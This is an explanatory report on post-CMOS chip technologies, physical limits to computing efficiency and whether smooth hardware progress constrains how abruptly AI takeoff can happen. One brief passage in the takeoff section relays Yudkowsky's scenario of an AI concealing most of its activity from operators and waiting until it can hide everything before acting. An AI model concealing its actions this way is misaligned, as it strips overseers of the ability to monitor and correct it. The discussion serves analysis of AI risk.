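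Electrical power may eventually limit these clusters as it has limited scientific machines. Pilz and colleagues project that, if the trends up to 2025 continue, the leading system of 2030 would cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts, compared with about 300 megawatts for Colossus. They expect companies to respond by training one AI model across several sites. The largest single machine could then stop growing while the computing power available to one project continued to rise.

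## Technologies that might replace today's transistors

Supercomputers and AI clusters are running into power limits partly because each new generation of CMOS transistors saves much less energy than generations did under Dennard scaling. Manufacturers can probably keep fitting more transistors onto a chip until the late 2030s. Researchers are also working on transistors made of other materials, and on machines that compute with light, superconducting currents or quantum states. Any of these would cause a jump in price-performance only if it was already much better on that measure than the chips it replaced when it first went on sale. That looks unlikely for AI work, mainly because arithmetic accounts for only part of an AI system's energy use and cost.

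### What remains within CMOS

Designers assemble chips from standard cells, small blocks such as a single logic gate. A common measure of a cell's area is its height multiplied by the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates. The Tom's Hardware article *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives both figures for the generations that imec, a Belgian research centre, expects. The last column is calculated from those figures.

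| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Current | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.54 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.89 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.25 |

On this roadmap, density grows by about 10% a year and doubles every seven years. The chip maker TSMC gives similar figures for its A14 process. 권 (2026), in *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁*, reports that A14 is about 20% denser than the 2-nanometre process and either runs 10% to 15% faster or uses 25% to 30% less power.

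The gate pitch stops shrinking around 2030, so later gains depend on using the third dimension. CMOS circuits pair two kinds of transistor, n-type and p-type, which respond to voltage in opposite ways. They now sit side by side, and a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks one on top of the other. In mid-2026 imec thought CFETs might enter production with A7 in 2033. By November its chief executive expected 2036, according to 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). IBM is more optimistic and hopes to produce its own stacked design within five years. It claims up to 50% more speed or 70% better energy efficiency than its 2-nanometre process, according to Shilov's *IBM goes sub-1nm, develops 0.7nm-class technology* (2026), but no manufacturer has announced a date for mass production.

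Backside power delivery is already in production, in Intel's 18A process. It moves the power lines to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front and wastes less voltage. The gains are modest, with Samsung reporting 8% more speed or 15% less power. TSMC's version fit a test processor into up to 10% less area, according to a summary from the VLSI Symposium (2026).

Manufacturers can also divide a chip into several smaller ones, called chiplets, and connect them in one package. A defect then ruins a small chip instead of a large one. Semiconductor Engineering's *CMOS 2.0* describes a more radical version, in which makers split a processor into layers, build each with the process that suits it best, and bond them together. Huawei already sells a phone chip with its logic folded onto two layers, which 快科技 reports is 53.5% denser than its predecessor. That equals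 more than four years of progress on imec's roadmap, but the manufacturer has to pay to process both layers, so cost per transistor may fall much less. Stacking also makes heat harder to remove, because more transistors share the same cooled surface.

### Landauer's bound

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. This lowers the entropy of the circuit by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so the surroundings must receive heat of at least

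*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature,

*E* = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) compares such limits with real chips. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, so one operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But one multiplication involves many bits. If it switches 480 transistors, as a simple 16-bit multiplier might, and each switch erases a bit, the H100 uses about half a million times the minimum. These ratios use *kT* ln 2 as the minimum per bit; the paper prints 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is *kT* without the factor ln 2.

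Most of that gap is out of reach for CMOS. A barrier of only *kT* ln 2 between 0 and 1 would hardly protect the bit from thermal noise, and Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage needs 10 to 100 times as much energy. Charging wires also takes energy, in proportion to their length and the square of the voltage. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire has barely changed since 2007, so savings have to come from shorter wires or lower voltages. In theory a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but its current would then change only about fourfold between on and off. Today's voltage is about 0.7 volts. If the practical minimum is 0.5 volts, wire energy can only halve, whereas at 0.1 volts it would fall 49-fold.

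Ho and colleagues ran a simulation over the plausible range of each quantity. Their central estimate is that CMOS can become about 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100, with a standard deviation of a factor of five. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as they report for graphics chips, that leaves about 21 years of progress. Better manufacturing alone would take around 50 years to deliver the same gain if it cut power by 25% to 30% every three years, as TSMC promises for A14, so most of the gain has to come from chip design.

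The energy limit also caps price-performance, however cheap chips become. Ho and colleagues calculate that running a $30,000 H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity. If the chip were free, a dollar would buy 11 times as much computing. If the chip were also 207 times as energy-efficient, a dollar would buy about 2,300 times as much, and no more unless electricity became cheaper. If price-performance kept improving at the recent 49% a year, AI chips would reach that ceiling in 19 years.

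### Transistors made of carbon or atom-thin sheets

Carbon nanotubes and two-dimensional materials would replace only the transistor's silicon channel, through which current flows, and chips would still use the digital logic of CMOS. A nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder 0.4 to 3 nanometres wide. The gate can control such a thin channel well even when it is very short, which reduces leakage.

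*High-Performance Carbon Nanotube Electronic Devices* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) reviews measurements of nanotube transistors. With a gate 5 nanometres long, changing the current tenfold took 73 millivolts in a nanotube transistor, compared with 85 in silicon and a theoretical minimum of 60 at room temperature. The product of energy and delay was about a tenth of that of comparable silicon devices. These results are impressive for single transistors, but working nanotube circuits are still small. TrendForce's *Chinese Team Achieved Major Breakthrough in Carbon Nanotube CFET Architecture* (2026) reports the first stacked logic made entirely of nanotubes, consisting of basic gates, a memory cell and a ring of five inverters.

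Purity is one obstacle, because about a third of nanotubes naturally conduct like metals and cannot switch off. Makers have to remove them. A chip with as many transistors as the H100 (80 billion) and ten tubes in each would contain 800 billion tubes. If one in a million were metallic, the chip would have about 800,000 faulty transistors. Leakage through the good tubes has fallen. *Boosting carbon nanotube transistors through γ-ray irradiation* reports leakage of 112 picoamperes per micrometre of width after irradiation, close to the low-power target of 100.

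Two-dimensional semiconductors such as molybdenum disulfide form sheets three atoms thick. In June 2026 imec, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML made both n-type and p-type transistors from these materials on one full-size wafer, with a gate pitch of 50 nanometres, close to that of current silicon. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route for industry-ready 2D-material-based transistors* (2026) reports that 94% of the transistors worked. That yield is a big step for a laboratory process, but a processor can tolerate almost no faulty transistors.

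Complete circuits lag even further behind. Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a simple computer, described in *A complementary two-dimensional material-based one instruction set computer*, that ran at up to 25 kilohertz, more than 100,000 times slower than a modern processor. Its switching energy of about 100 picojoules was at least a thousand times that of a silicon gate. According to *Medium-scale integrated circuits based on p-type 2D semiconducting MoTe2*, n-type circuits have passed 1,000 transistors, while p-type work has mostly been limited to single devices. The thin insulating film that a gate needs is also difficult to grow. It tends to form islands because the sheets offer few places for other atoms to bond, as *Post-Moore two-dimensional integrated electronics for angstrom-nodes* explains.

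Even a successful replacement for today's transistors might bring only a moderate gain. *A Valuable and Low-Budget Process Scheme of Equivalized 1 nm Technology Node* projects that two-dimensional channels would raise clock frequency by 28% to 36% at the same power. That equals two or three generations of silicon if each brings a gain like A14's, but only about nine months of progress at the rate AI chips have been improving.

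### Why a device gain shrinks in a whole system

Suppose a new device does arithmetic with a hundredth of the energy, and arithmetic accounts for 30% of the energy an AI system uses. If the old system used 100 units, the new one uses

70 + 30/100 = 70.3 units.

The hundredfold improvement cuts total energy use by about 30%, and a device that used no energy would cut it only slightly more. This is Amdahl's law applied to energy instead of time.

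The 30% is an illustration, but figures from Ho and colleagues suggest it is realistic. They put the energy of a 16-bit operation at about 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules), while the whole H100 uses about 700 femtojoules per operation. Fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5,000 femtojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes as much energy as 530 operations. Large matrix multiplications spread that energy over many operations, but other calculations do not.

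The effect on cost is even smaller. Saving 30% of $3,000 in electricity lowers the five-year cost of an H100 by less than 3%. A better device helps more if heat limits the chip's speed, because the designer can use the saved energy for more operations. At the same total power, the system in the example could do 42% more work. The other candidates also add costs that offset some or all of this gain.

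### Superconducting logic and the cost of cooling

A superconductor carries current without resistance. Superconducting logic represents bits as magnetic pulses that pass through Josephson junctions, each made of two superconductors separated by a thin barrier. A junction switches in a few picoseconds. At a typical current of 0.1 milliamperes, one pulse releases about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly 1/500 of the energy of the most efficient silicon gate in Ho and colleagues' figures.

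The usual circuits work at about 4 kelvin, however. Even a perfect refrigerator needs

(300 − 4.2) / 4.2 ≈ 70 joules

of work to remove one joule of heat from that temperature, and real ones need several times more. In the 100-unit example, superconducting arithmetic that used 0.3 units would need 21 more for ideal cooling. The total would be about 91 instead of 70. If the refrigerator were five times worse than ideal, the total would rise to 176, well above the old system.

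Cooling does not get around Landauer's bound either. Erasing a bit at 4.2 kelvin releases about 1/71 as much heat as at 300 kelvin, but the work needed to pump that heat out brings the total energy back to at least the room-temperature value.

Junctions are also much larger than modern transistors, and superconducting circuits have no memory as dense and cheap as DRAM. A chip that keeps fetching data from warm memory loses much of its speed and lets heat in through the wires.

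### Computing with light or inside the memory

Photonic and analog machines both use the physics of their components to do the main calculation in neural networks, multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers. In an analog memory array, each cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance, and each row receives one input as a voltage. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance multiplied by the voltage, and the currents in each column add together. The array therefore does all the multiplications at once, without moving the weights. In a photonic chip, light intensities or phases represent the inputs, and optical components do the multiplication by splitting, weakening and recombining the beams.

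The rest of the computer is digital, so converters have to turn numbers into voltages or light and turn the results back into numbers. An array with *n* rows and *n* columns performs 2*n*² operations and needs 2*n* conversions, or one conversion for every *n* operations. The table assumes, for illustration, that each conversion takes 10 picojoules, and adds this energy to that of the 100-unit system, in which digital arithmetic took 150 femtojoules per operation.

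| Array size | Conversion energy per operation | Total energy | Work per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 156 femtojoules | 101.6 | 0.98 |
| 256 × 256 | 39 femtojoules | 78.1 | 1.28 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 10 femtojoules | 72.3 | 1.38 |

Small arrays bring no gain in efficiency. Larger ones do, but each column adds up more noisy signals, and the converter has to distinguish finer differences, which takes more energy. Precision is therefore a main weakness of both methods. Size is the other main weakness of photonics, because a path for light has to be several hundred nanometres wide, whereas transistors on the H100 are about 100 nanometres apart.

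Software can reduce the gain further. If a fifth of the work does not suit the 256-by-256 array and stays on ordinary chips, total energy rises from 78 to 82 units. Developers also have to adapt their models to the errors of analog hardware. An array that is slow to rewrite is better suited to running a finished model than to training one.

### Reversible and thermodynamic computing

Landauer's bound applies only to operations that erase information. Reversible logic keeps enough information to run each step backwards, and recovers the energy stored in the circuit instead of turning it into heat. To do this, it has to charge its wires gradually. An ordinary gate loses half of *CV*² when it charges a wire with capacitance *C* to voltage *V*. If a reversible circuit spreads the charging over a time *t*, it loses about

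(*RC*/*t*) × *CV*²,

where *R* is the resistance. When *t* is 100 times *RC*, the loss is 1% of *CV*², a 50-fold saving.

Reversible computing saves energy but runs more slowly. Suppose a reversible chip costs as much as an H100, uses no energy and runs at a tenth of the speed. Matching one H100 would take ten chips, or $300,000 of hardware, to save $3,000 of electricity. Reversible computing therefore makes economic sense only if chips become much cheaper relative to power, or where heat is the limiting factor. Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate because it would require a fundamental redesign of CMOS circuits.

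Thermodynamic computing uses the random fluctuations that heat causes in circuits, which conventional chips are designed to resist. Designers set the connections between circuits so that each pattern appears with the desired probability. This could make random samples very cheap to produce, which would help with some statistical problems and some ways of generating images. Most of the computation in present language models is matrix multiplication, so the technology would do little for language models unless researchers found competitive ones built around sampling.

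### Why quantum speed-ups are not cheaper operations

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing *n* qubits takes 2^*n* numbers, called amplitudes, but measuring them yields only *n* ordinary bits. An algorithm gains speed by making the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, and researchers know how to do this only for certain problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules.

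A quantum computer can solve some problems in fewer steps, but each step is slow and expensive. Grover's algorithm, for example, searches *N* possibilities in about 0.79 × √*N* steps, whereas an ordinary computer needs *N*/2 on average. Suppose a quantum computer takes 10 microseconds per step, and a cluster of a million ordinary processors checks a billion possibilities a second on each processor. Both take 34 hours when *N* is about 2.5 × 10²⁰. The cluster is faster for any smaller search, while the quantum computer is ten times as fast as the cluster when *N* is 100 times larger.

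No single factor on a chart of operations per dollar can represent a quantum computer's advantage, because the advantage changes with the size of the problem and is absent for most programs. A quantum computer running 100,000 steps a second would be far too slow for the ordinary arithmetic of a neural network, of which an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. It would also have to load the network's billions of weights. Quantum computers could make one kind of calculation far cheaper and leave the price-performance of AI computing unchanged.

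### Which candidates could enter ahead

Analog computing in memory has the best chance of entering well above the incumbent for AI, because it attacks the cost of moving weights as well as the cost of arithmetic. Take an optimistic case in which arithmetic uses 30 units of energy, moving weights 50 and everything else 20, and the new technology cuts the first two a hundredfold. The total falls to 20.8, a 4.8-fold gain. If price-performance rose by the same factor, the jump would be

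ln(4.8) / 0.399 ≈ 3.9 years

at the recent growth rate of AI chips. Digital chips with 4-bit arithmetic already exploit the same tolerance for error, so the real lead would probably be smaller. To reach the 54-fold gain of a ten-year jump, a new technology would have to remove 98% of the cost of the whole system, including memory, networks and the manufacturer's margin.

Photonic arithmetic has a weaker case because it doesn't eliminate most data movement. Optical links between chips are more likely to be widely adopted. They already have an advantage over wires at longer distances, and imec expects future processors to include them. The first customers for superconducting logic could be users who already need very cold equipment, such as builders of quantum computers.

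Nanotube transistors may find niche uses in radio and space. Zhang and colleagues report nanotube transistors that amplify signals at frequencies above a terahertz, and the devices in the γ-ray study withstood over 100 times as much radiation as conventional silicon ones. Satellites were a similar early niche for solar cells.

Two-dimensional materials would more likely enter production through existing chip factories. imec's *The downside of a general-purpose technology platform* argues that splitting a chip into layers would make the materials easier to introduce, because only the layer with the densest logic would have to change. Imec's long-range roadmap puts transistors made from these materials in the 2040s, according to Wccftech. By then they would compete with silicon that had improved for another 15 years or more, and buyers would probably see them as one more generation of chips,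 somewhat better than the last.

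## Whether smooth hardware progress limits how abrupt AI takeoff can be

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater capability. Some writers expect it to be gradual, partly because the hardware that AI runs on has improved so steadily. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The price-performance of hardware improves smoothly.
2. AI capability depends on how much computing power developers use.
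3. AI capability will therefore rise smoothly too.

The record of AI chips is fairly good evidence that hardware progress is smooth, since even tensor cores brought a jump equal to only several years of earlier progress, and almost nobody disputes that computing power matters. But smooth hardware progress would limit how abrupt takeoff can be only if developers' use of computing power followed price-performance, better algorithms mattered little or arrived evenly, and a slightly better system was never much more useful than the one before.

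### Writers on each side

Moravec came closest to the simple argument that smooth hardware progress limits how abrupt takeoff can be. In a 1998 paper on matching the human brain, he argued that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines, which would mean that AI progress roughly tracks hardware progress. Kurzweil expected progress to accelerate, but he still put 16 years between human-level AI, in 2029, and the much larger change he calls the singularity, in 2045.

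The alignment researcher Paul Christiano bases his case for a gradual takeoff more on investment than on chips. In an essay that he and Yudkowsky debated in 2021, he argues that a slightly worse AI will come before an extremely powerful one and will already have a huge effect, because companies try hard to make AI useful and will not leave that value unused. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The economy would then grow by an average of about 19% a year for four years before it grew by 100% in one.

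Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts collected past jumps to provide a base rate for AI. They found a clear jump of more than a century's progress in 12 of their 38 trends. That is more of an upper limit than a typical rate, because they looked for trends likely to contain jumps. The two AI trends, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years. The neural network AlexNet made a famous advance in image recognition in 2012, but only two years of earlier data were available for comparison.

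Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thinks that smooth technological progress can have sudden effects. His examples include AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that added little to existing AI methods but broke the trend in playing strength. He also says that chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery of humans but far less than a tenth of their impact. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for general usefulness, whereas companies do select AI for it. Yudkowsky replies that humans still show how a small change in design can open up many kinds of work at once.

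The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He treats the speed of takeoff as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it, and neither has to follow the price of chips.

### Computing power and spending

The computing power developers buy equals price-performance times spending. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales make it possible to separate the two. Spending is in 2025 dollars.

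| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.1-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounted for 85% of the growth in total computing power in 2024 but only 43% in 2025, when buyers moved to Blackwell chips. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending rose 16-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so spending accounted for about three-quarters of the growth over that period. Total computing power grew more evenly than either spending or performance per dollar, but two yearly rates are too few to show that it generally does.

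The amount of computation in a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long the run lasts. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this total had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 for leading models. The price-performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips grew by about 41% a year at 16-bit precision over a similar period. If training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, better price-performance accounts for about 23% of the growth, and bigger budgets, longer runs and better use of the chips account for the rest.

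A developer can also change the size of a run suddenly. Suppose a company normally gives its largest run a tenth of its chips for two months. If it used half of them for four months instead, the run would get ten times as much computing power. With price-performance improving 49% a year, the same gain would take 5.8 years.

Spending on computing can't grow much faster than the economy forever. If it levelled off and chips kept improving at the recent rate, the computing power sold would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of more than threefold. That would strengthen the argument that smooth hardware progress limits how abrupt takeoff can be.

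### How fast algorithms lower the cost of a given ability

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the cost of reaching a given test score fell. They counted the tokens, or pieces of text, that each model processed during a test and multiplied the counts by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then used a regression to estimate the yearly change in cost for models with the same score. The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both cost and score.

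The cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, was a 4.7-fold fall a year, but it is based on 13 data points and doesn't rule out an increase.

To separate technical progress from falling profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models whose weights anyone can download. Any company can offer these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. For the science questions, their figures give

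5.3 ≈ 1.4 (hardware) × 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.2 (competition).

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 70% of the fall in cost and hardware for about 21%. "Algorithms" here covers everything the other factors don't explain, including better training data and small models trained on the output of larger ones. The result depends on counting only the best models. Among all downloadable models, the cost of achieving a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the gain from hardware alone.

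The same data show why computing power remains important. Although it became cheaper to match old scores, the cost of getting the best available score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the leading models were larger and reasoned for longer. Holding cost constant removes about half of the measured progress on the science questions.

Algorithmic progress could be fast without being abrupt. The regression can't show whether it was abrupt, because it assumes a constant rate of decline. Gundlach and colleagues did see one sudden drop in cost, among models that scored 40% to 60% on the science questions. They attribute it to competition, because downloadable models had no matching drop. But twenty months is too short a period to learn much about rare breakthroughs.

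### Hardware overhang

Steady hardware progress can make a jump in AI larger by creating a hardware overhang, which is computing power that already exists and that a new AI method could use at once. Bostrom considered a case in which programmers lack one essential idea while computers keep getting better. When somebody has the idea, the resulting AI can immediately run on all the hardware built in the meantime. If computing power per dollar grew 49% a year, a ten-year wait would give the AI 54 times as much of it.

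AI companies now use nearly all the chips they can get, so there is little idle hardware that a new idea could suddenly put to use. Training still creates an overhang, because it takes far more computing power than running one copy of the finished model. For a standard language model, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, while generating a token takes about two. Suppose a cluster trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. At the same efficiency, the cluster could use the finished model to generate 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 10 million a second. That is enough to run about a million copies at ten tokens a second each.

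Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. Even at a fifth of the training efficiency, the cluster that trained the model could run 200,000 copies of it as soon as training ended.

How much a new model changes depends on the previous one. The new model adds little if the developer was already running 200,000 copies of one that was almost as good, but if the old model could not do the work at all, the developer gains a large workforce in a day.

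### Tasks that need many correct steps

A small difference between two models can matter a lot when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. The table assumes that the error rate halves every year.

| Year | Errors per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
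|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 92% | 0.03% | 86 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 96% | 1.8% | 173 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 98% | 14% | 346 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 99% | 37% | 693 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 99.5% | 61% | 1,386 |

An employer who needs the long task done would see almost nothing useful for two years, then a fairly capable worker two years later. Yet the last column, which resembles METR's measure of task length, would form a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Christiano's side can argue that a success rate of 2% or 14% gives plenty of warning, and Yudkowsky's side can reply that hardly anyone changes their plans because of a system that fails 86% of the time.

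A better method could also move a model past most of the table's rows at once. If a model learned in year 0 to catch and correct nine out of ten of its mistakes, its success rate on the long task would rise from 0.03% to 45% on the same hardware.

Aviation provides a real example of a threshold. AI Impacts counts the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, as a jump in the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean, equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Aircraft had been improving since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing speed until they could fly the whole way.

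Yudkowsky describes a more worrying threshold. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have a reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. Its behaviour could then change suddenly even if its skill at concealment had improved slowly.

### Smooth progress can still be fast

Even without thresholds, a smooth takeoff could be short. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, assumes that capability rises continuously with "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms). The length of takeoff then depends on how fast effective compute grows and how much more of it is needed to automate all human work than to automate a fifth.

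Davidson's tentative central estimates were a 3,000-fold gap and growth of about 20-fold a year, which give a takeoff of about three years. A tenfold gap and 100-fold annual growth give six months, while a 100-million-fold gap and threefold annual growth give 16 years. None of these cases contains a jump. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such a path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous everywhere but still dangerously steep.

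### AI that improves its own hardware

The fastest of these growth rates require AI to speed up its own development. In 2025, researchers at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguished three feedback loops. The delays in the table are rough typical values.

| Loop | What AI improves | Delay before developers benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and training methods | Hours to months, to test an idea and perhaps train a new model |
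| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing processes | A year or more for a new design, then several months in the factory |
| Chip production | The number of factories and machines that make chips | Several years to build and equip a factory |

Amdahl's law also applies to the chip industry, because faster thinking shortens only part of the delay before new chips arrive. Suppose a new chip takes 24 months to design and another 12 to test, manufacture and install. If AI made design ten times as fast, the total would fall from 36 months to 14.4, so new chips would arrive only 2.5 times as fast. Even if design were instant, each new chip would still take a year.

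Once a better chip is in production, it spreads quickly. By Epoch AI's figures, chips sold in 2025 made up 71% of all the AI computing power sold from 2023 to 2025. Building new factories takes much longer, as the memory shortage showed. Robots might eventually speed up construction, but they would have to be built first.

The chip-technology loop is also limited because CMOS chips could improve in price-performance by only roughly another 2,300-fold at present electricity prices. That is a large gain, but the delays make it hard to achieve within months, so a takeoff that fast would have to come mainly from software.

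### Whether scarce chips would slow the software loop

The software loop can be written as a short equation. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *R* the total research done so far, and suppose that *S* is proportional to *R*^*r*. If AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, the amount of AI labour is proportional to *S*, so

d*R*/d*t* ∝ *R*^*r*.

If *r* is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips. If *r* is less than 1, the growth rate falls because the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than AI's ability to find them.

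Research also needs experiments, however, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

Ten times as much labour with the same chips then gives 10^0.55 (about 3.5) times as much progress. With this formula, the loop above accelerates only if 0.55*r* > 1, rather than *r* > 1, so *r* has to exceed about 1.8.

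Whether chips would hold the loop back depends partly on whether enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power, as the formula assumes. If every useful idea needs a test that uses a certain amount of computing power, the computing power available limits the rate of progress. For example, if the rate is 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*C*), where *L* and *C* are labour and computing power relative to today, unlimited labour can only double it while computing power stays at today's level.

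The formula also treats the number of experiments a chip can run as fixed. Better algorithms might reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments as *S* grew. If the number of experiments grew in proportion to *S*, the condition would return to *r* > 1. People at Forethought think that researchers could make a lot of progress by running smaller experiments and choosing them better. Sceptics reply that some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so the most informative tests will still need a lot of compute.

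### Research acceleration in 2026

Late in 2026 METR tried to measure how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

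Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

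Including unreleased models changes the estimated speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding more internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Greenblatt, who follows the field closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

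A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. Let *a* and *b* be the earlier logarithmic growth rates of training compute and algorithms. Doubling their sum requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of

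(2(*a* + *b*) − *a*) / *b* = 2 + *a*/*b*.

Cotra estimates this factor at about 2.5 to 3, but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the factor, or four- to ninefold. Easy improvements also run out sooner when progress is fast, so Cotra thinks the current figure may be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

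Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out. After accounting for those extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. The formula gives a share below half if research computing rose in step with effective labour, because labour would then account for 55% of the combined gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. On this reading, hardware supply still matters a good deal, because a company has a limited number of chips it can move from other work into research.

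OpenAI's figures show that automation is still uneven. In its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. In a September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of research activity because research has many other bottlenecks.

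AI researchers also need chips. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Agents, experiments and paying customers all compete for the same hardware.

### What hardware can rule out

At the growth rates of 2024 and 2025, yearly sales of AI computing power would take about four years to rise a hundredfold. If the work done by AI rose that much within a few months, most of the increase would have to come from better software or from chips that were already running something else. Hardware trends therefore make a sudden takeoff driven by new chips very unlikely.

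The cost of running the newest systems could also make takeoff more gradual. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to get a top score. At that price, few employers would replace a person with AI. But if the cost fell five- to tenfold a year, the same result would cost $30 to $120 two years later. If it fell 31-fold a year, as it did for the highest scores on the science questions, the result would cost about $3. High prices can delay widespread use by a year or two, but probably not by decades.

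Neither limit rules out Yudkowsky's main scenario, in which a better algorithm crosses a threshold on hardware its developer already owns. Christiano's best reply comes from how people use AI now. OpenAI's researchers use thousands of dollars' worth of agents a day even though those agents fail at more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, as one would expect if a slightly worse AI is already very valuable. Yudkowsky can answer that these are well-defined tasks inside a company that faces few outside barriers to using AI, and that a system able to work around such barriers might still arrive suddenly. Chip prices provide almost no evidence about which of them is right.
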